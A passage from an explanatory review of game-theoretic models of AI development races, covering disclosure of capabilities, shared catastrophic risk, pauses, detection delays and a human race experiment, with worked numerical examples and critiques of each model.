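1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and

kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is k or more.

With public information, it is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e, and

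1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is e or more.

For two teams, these formulas and the earlier one for teams with no information give the following risks:

| Enmity (e) | Capability weight (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

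In every row, the race is safest when teams have no information about capabilities. But the third row is an exception to the general claim that more information means more danger, because the race there is safer when both capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, which they say occurs when enmity and µ are both low.

The first row helps to explain this. Suppose e and µ are both 1 and the leader has a capability of 0.8. With private information, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 whatever its rival's capability. With public information, it chooses 0.05 if its rival's capability is 0.75, but 0.7 if its rival's is 0.1. The rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so disclosure makes half of these races safer and half more dangerous, and the leader's average safety level is still 0.4.

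Lower enmity strengthens the case for disclosure. When teams know each other's capabilities, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level for any given lead, up to the maximum, but the same change raises a team's safety level by only a third when capabilities are private. In the third row, disclosure makes the race safer in two thirds of cases.

A higher µ has the opposite effect because safety cannot go above 1. Large leads become more common, but once the leader is fully careful, a larger lead adds no safety. Narrow leads remain as dangerous as before. With two teams and e = 0.5, public information becomes the riskier case when µ exceeds about 1.67.

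The difference becomes large when µ is very high. If e is 1 and µ is 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. With private information, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. With public information, a disaster can happen whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are highly capable.

Teams choosing before they learned anything would also prefer the safer arrangement. At that point, each has the same chance of winning in all three cases, so only the chance of a disaster affects its expected payoff. In the race that Bova and colleagues used for their windfall clause (the last row of the table), each team's expected payoff is 0.75 with no information, 0.61 with private information and 0.58 with public information. Competitors might therefore find it easiest to agree on what to disclose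 before anyone knows who is ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information about capabilities when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy may make it harder to build trust. Less trust could mean more enmity, which increases the risk in every version of the model.

### When more teams lower the risk

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams has two opposite effects on safety. A team at any given capability takes less care because it faces more rivals. But the winner is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams take more care.

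If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the first effect is stronger, and going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. If µ is 5 instead, the second effect is stronger, and the risk falls from 3% to 1.3%.

With two teams and µ = 5, a team takes less than full care only if its capability is below 1.5. The winner falls below this threshold only if both teams do, which happens 9% of the time. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, but all five fall below it only about 8% of the time. When all teams are below the threshold, the best of five is also likely to be nearer to it than the best of two, so its safety level is likely to be closer to 1. On average, a winner below the threshold has a one in three chance of causing a disaster with two teams and a one in six chance with five.

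When enmity (e) is 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%. The extra teams can matter more when enmity is very low. If e is 0.1 and µ is 2, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 10% to 3%.

This is a weak argument for splitting up a large AI project. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities. Teams that remembered would be closer to the public-information case, where extra teams always add risk because they narrow the expected gap between first and second place. With µ = 1, that gap averages 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five.

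### How luck changes the effect of disclosure

In the 2013 model, public information is dangerous in close races, because a team can turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting safety slightly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, luck also affects who wins, so even teams that know they are equally capable take some care, and they take more when decisiveness (m) is low.

Disclosure still leads teams that discover a wide gap to compete less, and teams that discover they are close to cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In their main simulation, with two teams, µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when m is below 6 and safer when m is above 6. They also prove that having no information is at least as safe as having private information, whatever the value of m.

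The balance shifts because a fall in m discourages safety cuts more when capabilities are public. In a highly decisive public race, the leader chooses its safety level so that the two teams' scores are almost equal, where a small change in performance most affects who wins. A small fall in m, which gives luck a larger role, therefore removes much of the reward for cutting safety. When capabilities are private, the scores are usually further apart, so teams respond less to the same change in m.

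*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and its 2022 version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, both conclude that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. But high decisiveness doesn't always make public information riskier. In the 2013 model, where decisiveness is unlimited, public information is still safer when e = 0.5 and µ = 1.

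Any advantage of secrecy in the simulation must disappear as m becomes very large and the race becomes most decisive, because at the simulation's values of µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the formulas from the 2013 model give a risk of about 49.5% with either private or public information. The advantage would remain at other values. If µ were 2, the risk in the 2013 model would be 30% with private information and 38% with public information.

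Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps while a technology is new and progress is uncertain, but that secrecy is safer near the end of a race or in a well-established field. Switching from openness to secrecy would be difficult. Teams that had been open for years would still have good estimates of each other's capabilities when they started keeping secrets. They would also have to agree on when the race had become decisive, and a team that had fallen behind might have its own reasons to want more or less secrecy.

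In a summary of the study for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about capabilities but still invested heavily in safety. They say this contradicts the 2013 model. Their explanation is that progress was uncertain enough to make reckless haste unattractive, even to laboratories that knew they were close.

The 2013 model can also explain this behaviour if enmity (e) was low, because a leader takes full care whenever its lead is at least e. It is also hard to infer a safety level from heavy spending, since a laboratory could spend a lot on safety and still take much less care than the technology required. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

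### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of disclosure with four cases, mostly from the Cold War. They classify each by what the states knew and by how far the laggard was behind a capable leader, and then judge how much risk the laggard took:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons programme | High risk: the missile race |
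| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The 2013 formulas give the same pattern. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.9. With private information, a laggard with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.53, while one with a capability of 0.1 chooses 0.07. With public information, the close laggard chooses the lower level, 0.1, and the distant one chooses 0.5.

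The main argument for disclosure comes from the missile race. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was behind, and that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

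The dates don't support this argument well. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so it built most of them after discovering that it was ahead. According to the model, this discovery should have calmed the race. The case also involves deception, which the model leaves out. In the model, a team with private information doesn't know its rival's capability, but it isn't misled about the range of values that capability could take.

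The 2013 model suggests why a government might want to deceive its rivals. If two teams have e = 0.5 and both know that the true gap between them is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the second team chooses 0.1. If the second team wrongly believed the gap was 0.4, it would choose 0.4, and the leader could then win with a level of almost 0.5. Because a team can gain by exaggerating its lead, its rivals have good reason to doubt its claims unless they can check them. Boasting therefore doesn't create public information on its own, and the Soviet Union, with four missiles, would not have wanted anyone to check its claims.

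A second example of overestimating a rival comes from the Second World War. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. His remark supports the idea that information can calm a race, although it doesn't show that the American government would have stopped.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate how disclosure can be dangerous. Before October 1957, each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 that month, he gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard project, and the United States launched its first satellite less than four months later.

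The Sputnik launch revealed the Soviet Union's capability, but it also won the race for the first satellite and proved that launching one was possible. Americans may have been reacting to the loss, or to the prestige at stake, rather than to the news that the race was close. The classification is also open to dispute, because the missile race and the space race involved the same two states in the same years, yet one counts as a private race with a large gap and the other as a public race with a small one.

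South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is supposed to show that secrecy can prevent a close race. South Africa began the programme in 1971 and had assembled its first weapon by 1979 and five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country, but other states did not know how far the programme had advanced. South Africa's rivals did not respond with their own weapons programmes.

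It is not clear who South Africa's close rivals were. Emery-Xu and colleagues name the two superpowers as its adversaries, but both already had nuclear weapons and were far ahead. If the relevant rivals were less advanced states, they may have been unable to compete even with full knowledge of South Africa's capabilities. In either case, secrecy may have had little to do with the absence of a race.

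The Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates a large, visible gap in capabilities. Most nuclear powers' stockpiles are public knowledge, and states such as Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build a bomb but do not try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's decision to pursue the bomb to high enmity. But states under the treaty also get access to peaceful nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they build weapons. These incentives could explain their restraint even if knowledge of stockpiles had no effect.

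These cases make the mechanism easier to understand but add little evidence that it is correct. There is only one case in each box, so Emery-Xu and colleagues may have chosen cases that fit. The evidence also mostly concerns whether states built weapons and how fast, while the model predicts how much care they took. A better test would first classify many races by information and gap, then look at how many precautions each state took.

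### Seeing what a rival does

In these models, public information means that teams know each other's capabilities. They still choose their safety levels at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. The outcome can be very different if a team can also see its rival's safety level.

When the two teams with e = 0.5 both know the gap is 0.1 and choose at the same time, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If the second team instead commits to full safety first and the leader can see this, the leader can also choose full safety and still win. The risk then falls to zero. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 1, and the second team's rises from 0.1 to 0.5 even though it still loses.

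Letting the leader choose first also helps. The leader's best choice is to take full care and let the second team win with a safety level just under 0.9, which leaves a risk of about 10%. The leader's payoff is then about 0.45, more than twice what it would get by winning the original race.

Both results require the first choice to be binding as well as visible. If the first team could secretly cut its safety later, its rival would expect it to do so and would not rely on its promise. The second team's offer also depends on enmity being below 1, because at e = 1 that team gets nothing from a safe defeat and so gains nothing by making the race safer.

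This supports a distinction Bostrom draws in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* between several kinds of openness. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, while openness about capabilities might tighten competition. A company could in principle publish its safety procedures, or let an outsider check them, without revealing how close it is to its next major advance.

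In the evolutionary model that Cimpeanu and colleagues adopted from Han's group, too, others can observe a team's conduct but not its capabilities. A team that rushes risks being found out and losing sales. This discourages rushing, but rivals don't learn from it that they are close in capability.

The distinction is less clear in a race that lasts for some time, because a sudden rise in a rival's capability is evidence that it has been moving fast. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for the gap between the AI systems that companies have released and the often secret ones they use internally. In its model, a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival only after a delay. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms to keep to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find in *Racing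 to Ruin* that firms push the technology further when they learn about each other more slowly.

These results appear to conflict with the advice to keep capabilities secret in highly decisive races, but teams use information differently in the two kinds of model. In the 2013 model and its extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams make a single choice, so they can only use news about capabilities to judge how close the race is. When firms can respond to each other over time, they can also use it to check whether a rival is holding back. Secrecy may therefore help competitors that have no prospect of cooperating, but undermine those that are trying to slow down together.

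*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, because each side can stop cooperating if the other does. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise suggest technology sharing or payments to keep weak laggards out of a race. For this to work, the leader must be able to see whether the laggard is keeping its promise, not just how capable it was when it signed.

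## Why the risk of shared catastrophe does not always stop a race

An obvious objection to race models is that nobody would race for a prize that might kill them. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many philosophy students, once they grasp the argument for existential risk from superintelligence, ask why people are still building it.

A team may race despite the risk of shared catastrophe if it cannot ensure that nobody builds the AI. If its rivals carry on regardless, it can only choose between building the AI itself and letting someone else build it, and the danger may be much the same either way. Models of shared catastrophe reach different conclusions about whether the danger deters anyone, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one team holds back.

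### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy an AI worth V. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader gets the rest. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer a loss, D. The expected payoffs are

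leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it does not affect which is larger. If the follower's share, S, is below half, leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The expected payoff is −130 for leading and −200 for following, so leading is better by 70. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs fall to −1,930 and −2,000, and leading is still better by 70.

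Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of V at which a state prefers to lead despite expecting a loss from doing so. In the example, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. With D at 10,000, it still starts at 12.5 but extends to about 2,500. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of V in which states would race despite expecting a loss.

### What the follower expects

The cancellation requires that somebody will deploy in any case. Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect the peace to continue, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −200. With the same numbers as before, a first strike would be attractive only if it were worth more than 262.5, and this threshold rises with D. The same threshold would apply to AI if one state's restraint led the other to hold back.

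In an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, states decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan argues that in a race already under way, the rival accelerates by default. The two models can therefore assume equally bad disasters and still give different results about racing, because they make different assumptions about whether a rival would respond to restraint.

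The cancellation also requires the AI to be equally safe whoever deploys it. In the example, if the rival would take longer and deploy an AI with a 90% chance of being safe, the state would lose only 100 on average by following. It would still lose 130 on average by leading, so it should let its rival go first. If the rival's AI would have only a 70% chance of being safe, the state would lose 300 on average by following, and the advantage of leading would grow from 70 to 170.

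Tan calls this extra reason to lead the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference in safety, so a state that fears disaster and distrusts its rival's precautions has a particularly strong reason to race. If each state believes it is the safer one, both will hurry. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

The 2013 model leads to almost the opposite conclusion about D, because a worse disaster lowers enmity (e), which encourages teams to take more care. Teams in that model choose how safe their AI will be, whereas the states in Tan's comparison take the AI's safety at deployment as given and decide only who deploys it.

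Tan also doubts that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would slow the race. It might raise both states' estimates of D, but D has cancelled out. It could also lower their estimates of π, but in the example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the value at which leading becomes worthwhile only from 12.5 to 25. The argument still assumes that the rival will deploy, however. An accident could matter a great deal if it persuaded each state that the other was now willing to wait.

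Tan proposes a penalty that only the leader pays. Under the paper's formula, a penalty of 2D for an unsafe AI would make the leader count the loss to both states, so it would deploy only when their combined expected payoff was positive. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, and thinks the penalty is more useful for accidents that people survive. The paper also describes a variant in which the leader forfeits a deposit whenever it deploys without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In the example, a deposit of 400 would then be enough, instead of a penalty of 2,000, because a leader that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it.

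Sharing the prize could achieve the same result, but the follower would need to receive about 49% of the AI's value. The split has to be almost equal because D doesn't discourage a state from leading, which leaves only the small cost of deployment to hold it back.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

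In the model, firms expect to gain when AGI is achieved if the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they expect to lose and race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Firms may stay in a race that they all expect to lose from, because dropping out would not protect them from a disaster. Suppose equal firms compete for a prize of 100, and there is a 40% chance of a disaster that prevents anyone from winning and costs every firm 60, including any that has dropped out. With two firms, each expects to gain 6. With three, each expects to lose 4, and with four, each expects to lose 9. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 24, so it stays in. This example keeps the risk fixed, but in the actual model it rises with the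 number of firms, which lowers their expected payoffs further.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical industry size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can invest more in both safety and capability. A cap on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe, even if it would help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

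A firm can also gain by convincingly committing to a slower and safer approach, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. This may leave all of them better off. A public project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect on private firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such measures improve welfare in some environments, so the choice between them depends on the market. Under their model, AI companies may also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules would relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety.

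### How far firms go before they stop

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's restraint can change what its rival does. Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop. The model treats stopping as irreversible because rebuilding teams and infrastructure would be very costly. A firm that has stopped still profits from its existing technology, but its rival's further progress reduces those profits. The risk of catastrophe depends on the most advanced technology and lasts until both firms have stopped.

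A firm that continues a little longer raises its future profits but risks losing them all. If its rival has stopped, the firm continues only while the percentage growth in its profits would exceed the risk of disaster over the same period. For example, it would continue for another month if doing so would raise profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of disaster, but it would stop if the risk were 4%.

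Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology advances. It always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. When firms can see each other stop, it never advances beyond the point at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its equally advanced rival would go no further. That assumption is too optimistic, because a real rival may keep advancing, so if a firm would stop even under it, the danger must outweigh the competitive gain.

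In one of their examples, these limits are far apart. Progress raises the total value of a firm's market by 30% a year, and a firm level with a rival that has stopped advancing gains another 50% a year by taking its customers. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year, and that rate grows by 40% a year. All rates compound continuously. A monopolist would stop after about 1.9 years, when the accumulated chance of disaster is 44%. The upper limit comes after about 3.5 years, when that chance is 78%, so firms that are certain to stop may still stop too late to avoid disaster.

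Firms stop at the upper limit because each can see what the other does. If one stops there, the second firm notices immediately. With its rival stopped permanently, the second firm no longer gains enough from continuing, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger without leaving it behind. The firms don't need a treaty, but each must know that the other is rational and that a stop is permanent.

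Unlike the states in Tan's model, these firms stop earlier when the danger is greater. If the danger in the example were twice as high at every level of technology, the upper limit would come after 1.7 years instead of 3.5. The accumulated risk by then would be 63%, lower than before because the firms would have stopped so much sooner.

### When a rival is slow to notice

A firm that stops is in a worse position if its rival takes time to find out, because until then the firm loses ground and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as varying randomly around an average.

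The main example is a race already past the upper limit. Each firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Racing would lead to disaster after one year on average. If both firms stop immediately, each firm's discounted profits total 10 times its current annual profit. If both race until the disaster, the total is 1.18 times. If one firm stops but its rival never notices and keeps racing, the firm that stopped gets 0.74 times.

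If the average delay is longer than 15 years, neither firm gains by being the only one to stop, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh point out that there may also be equilibria in which the firms stop. The 15-year limit is surprisingly long for a race that would probably end in disaster within a year or two, but a safe future is worth so much more than a short race that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time is valuable.

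With shorter delays, both firms are sure to stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first. If the average delay is one year, a firm that stops first gets a payoff of 4.7, while a firm that keeps developing until it sees that its rival has stopped gets 6.9. The firms are therefore in a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in. Holding out hurts both firms, because the danger continues and each firm's progress erodes the other's profits.

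Faster detection shortens this contest. With an average detection delay of about five weeks, a firm gets 8.9 from stopping first and 9.5 from stopping second, so it has little reason to hold out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the expected time firms spend beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

### How faster detection can hurt before it helps

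Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm is certain its rival is rational, and let firms suspect that a rival might never stop, whatever it sees. They measure trust by the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. If trust is low, both firms always race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium and never stop in another. If trust is high, two rational firms will probably stop. When the average delay in the example above is four years, intermediate trust runs from about 7% to 30%.

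These boundaries move as detection gets faster. The table gives a firm's expected payoff, calculated from their formulas, when the firm believes there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Wait for proof that such a rival has stopped | Stop first, if a rational rival waits for proof | Race until disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
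| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 2 years | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs four years to detect that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so two rational firms that expect each other to stop now will both do so. If detection takes two years, proof comes soon enough to be worth waiting for. Each firm then wants proof before it stops, but neither will stop first because racing has a higher payoff. Faster detection therefore removes the possibility that both firms stop, and the race continues until disaster.

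At six months, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing, because a rational rival would notice and follow fairly soon. An endless race is no longer certain, but at this level of trust two rational firms might still race forever with a probability of up to 90%. If trust were 30%, that limit would be about 4%. Below about 5% trust, even instant detection would not stop the race in this example.

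These levels of trust look low only because racing is almost hopeless in the example. They also don't guarantee safety. If a firm correctly estimates an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational, there is about a 92% chance that the rival will carry on until disaster regardless. A modest improvement in monitoring may therefore not help unless firms also have more reason to trust each other.

Tan expects monitoring to have mixed effects for a different reason. Proof that a rival is years away from deploying would let a state take its time, but proof that the rival is about to deploy could provoke a rush to deploy first. Tan is concerned with information about capabilities, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch for a decision to stop.

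### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask whether a purely self-interested state would pause. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control is worth −C. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and a pausing state has none. A logistic contest like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues use determines each state's chance of winning, so pausing lowers that chance, but not to zero.

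If two equal states have W = 1 and a decisiveness (m) of 10, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When C is 1, racing against a pausing rival has an expected payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.5 for pausing too, so a state prefers to race. When C is 3, the expected payoff from racing falls to 0.33, so it prefers to pause. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing too, because pausing would leave the rival with an 82% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster if it won.

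The outcome also depends on whether one state is ahead. The table gives the stable outcomes for the same contest. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Either both pause or both race | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

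When C is 3, a large gap between the leader and the laggard makes a joint pause impossible. The leader does not need to race, but the laggard has almost no chance of winning unless it does. If the laggard races while the leader is careful, the laggard wins about 38% of the time and the overall risk of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

Roussel and colleagues present these results as support for a moratorium on superintelligence, but a pause in their formulas is closer to very careful development, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence. In a real moratorium, neither would build it, and a state that broke the agreement might be sure to win. If W is 1 and both states value the status quo at 0.5, each would keep to the moratorium only if C were above 2.3, instead of 1.6 in the original formulas. If they valued the status quo at 0.2, C would have to be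 above 4.3.

They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. This is evidence of concern, but it does not establish that any government considers losing control more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Governments may also have raised their estimates of W, which would make a pause harder to sustain.

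### Waiting for a rival to test first

If a failure would be survivable, a firm may want its rival to deploy first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each deploy an AI now or test it privately and decide later. If a firm deploys now, everyone learns whether its AI is safe. The firm can withdraw an unsafe AI, but it pays for part of the harm the AI causes. If the AI is safe, the firm keeps a larger market share than a rival that enters later.

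If private tests are perfectly accurate, a firm learns nothing from deploying early that it could not learn from a test. The two firms would earn more in total by testing first, on the assumption that an untested AI loses money on average. Both may still deploy immediately because each fears losing customers to the other. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

This race is more likely when the two firms' systems are similar, which may happen if both use the same methods. A head start takes customers from a rival only if the rival's AI is also safe. Suppose each AI has a 70% chance of being safe. If the risks are independent, a firm with a safe AI has a 70% chance of facing a rival whose AI is also safe. If the two systems share all their flaws, that chance rises to 100%, so a head start is worth more.

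But similarity also makes a rival's experience more informative. If the systems share all their flaws and private tests are poor, each firm can learn whether its own AI is safe by letting the other deploy first. Fewer firms may then deploy early than would maximize their joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that as the probability that an AI is unsafe rises, competition first leads to hasty deployment, then leads to too little early deployment, and finally has no effect because no firm would deploy without testing.

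Choi and colleagues answer the objection about racing for a deadly prize differently from Tan, because in their model waiting protects a firm. If a rival's AI fails, the rival bears the liability and the firm learns from the failure. In Tan's model, waiting provides no protection because the follower suffers as much as the leader. Choi and colleagues' result therefore applies better to harmful products that a firm can withdraw than to a loss of control that nobody can reverse. For survivable failures, they suggest better-designed liability, smaller first-mover advantages and less similarity between systems, with direct regulation where these are not enough.

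### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped than if both raced. In a coordination problem, each side prefers to stop if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. The two games differ in whether a team would keep racing if it knew its rival had stopped.

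The same race can change from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with limits at 1.9 and 3.5 years, two evenly matched firms would do best to stop together after about one year, when the accumulated risk is 22%. From then until 3.5 years, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from stopping together, but if one stopped, the other would want to continue. After 3.5 years, they have a coordination problem, because each would stop if it saw the other stop.

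In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states likewise face a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and a coordination problem when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. The claim that the race is just a coordination problem is therefore true only once the danger is high enough, and by then the teams may already have taken most of the risk.

Public statements do little to show whether AI companies face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis and Amodei's support for a joint pause is consistent with both, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also favour one. If the companies face a coordination problem, credible evidence that rivals have stopped may be enough to get each of them to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company with that evidence would take the opportunity to get ahead, so an agreement to pause would also need penalties or some other way to change the payoffs.

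### What separates racing from stopping

A team has a selfish reason to stop only if stopping reduces the danger it faces. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, stopping always does so because all danger ends when development does. In another version, the danger stays at the highest level reached, as it might if existing systems could still cause a disaster. A firm then weighs the growth in its profits only against the additional danger from going further. In the example with an upper limit at 3.5 years, the limit disappears if firms discount the future at 10% a year, so the result no longer ensures that they stop. Level firms gain 80% a year from continuing, while the additional danger never offsets more than 40%.

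Rivals must also notice when a firm stops and be willing to respond. If they never notice, a firm does worse by stopping than by racing at every level of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's delayed-detection example, just as D has no effect in Tan's model. If they can notice, greater danger makes stopping more attractive. In the same example, a firm gains by stopping alone if rivals take less than 15 years on average to notice, and doubling the danger would raise that limit to 35 years.

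The winner's advantage, W, determines how much a state risks by pausing. For two equal states with C = 1 and decisiveness (m) of 10, Roussel and colleagues' formulas make a joint pause stable if W is below about 0.77, and a joint race stable if W is above about 0.2. Between those values, the states could maintain a pause they had already reached, but each would race if it expected the other to.

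## How people and language models behave in experimental races

When a race has more than one stable outcome, the formal models can't predict which one real competitors would reach. Experiments can at least show what people choose under similar incentives.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned Han and colleagues' round-based race model into an online game for pairs of people. Each person played a company developing a technology.

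### The rules of the game

In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The company with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. But playing Unsafe raised the winner's risk of a setback at the end, which would lose it all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Tied companies each faced this risk too, but a company that lost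 the race kept its small earnings.

The table gives a company's average earnings if both companies make the same choice in every round, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The company plays Unsafe, its rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| The company plays Safe, its rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

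At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a company that must always play Safe or always play Unsafe faces a coordination problem, in which it does best by matching its rival. But companies can also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds, and the game strongly rewards a little Unsafe play even when constant Unsafe play would be ruinous. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

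### What people did

The three versions of the game had 98, 105 and 138 participants, in order of increasing risk. From the second round on, they played Unsafe 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no significant difference. At the highest risk level, a winner who played Unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

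People played Unsafe more often at the 10% level, but this evidence is weak. The researchers added that level later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level. The difference in play is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

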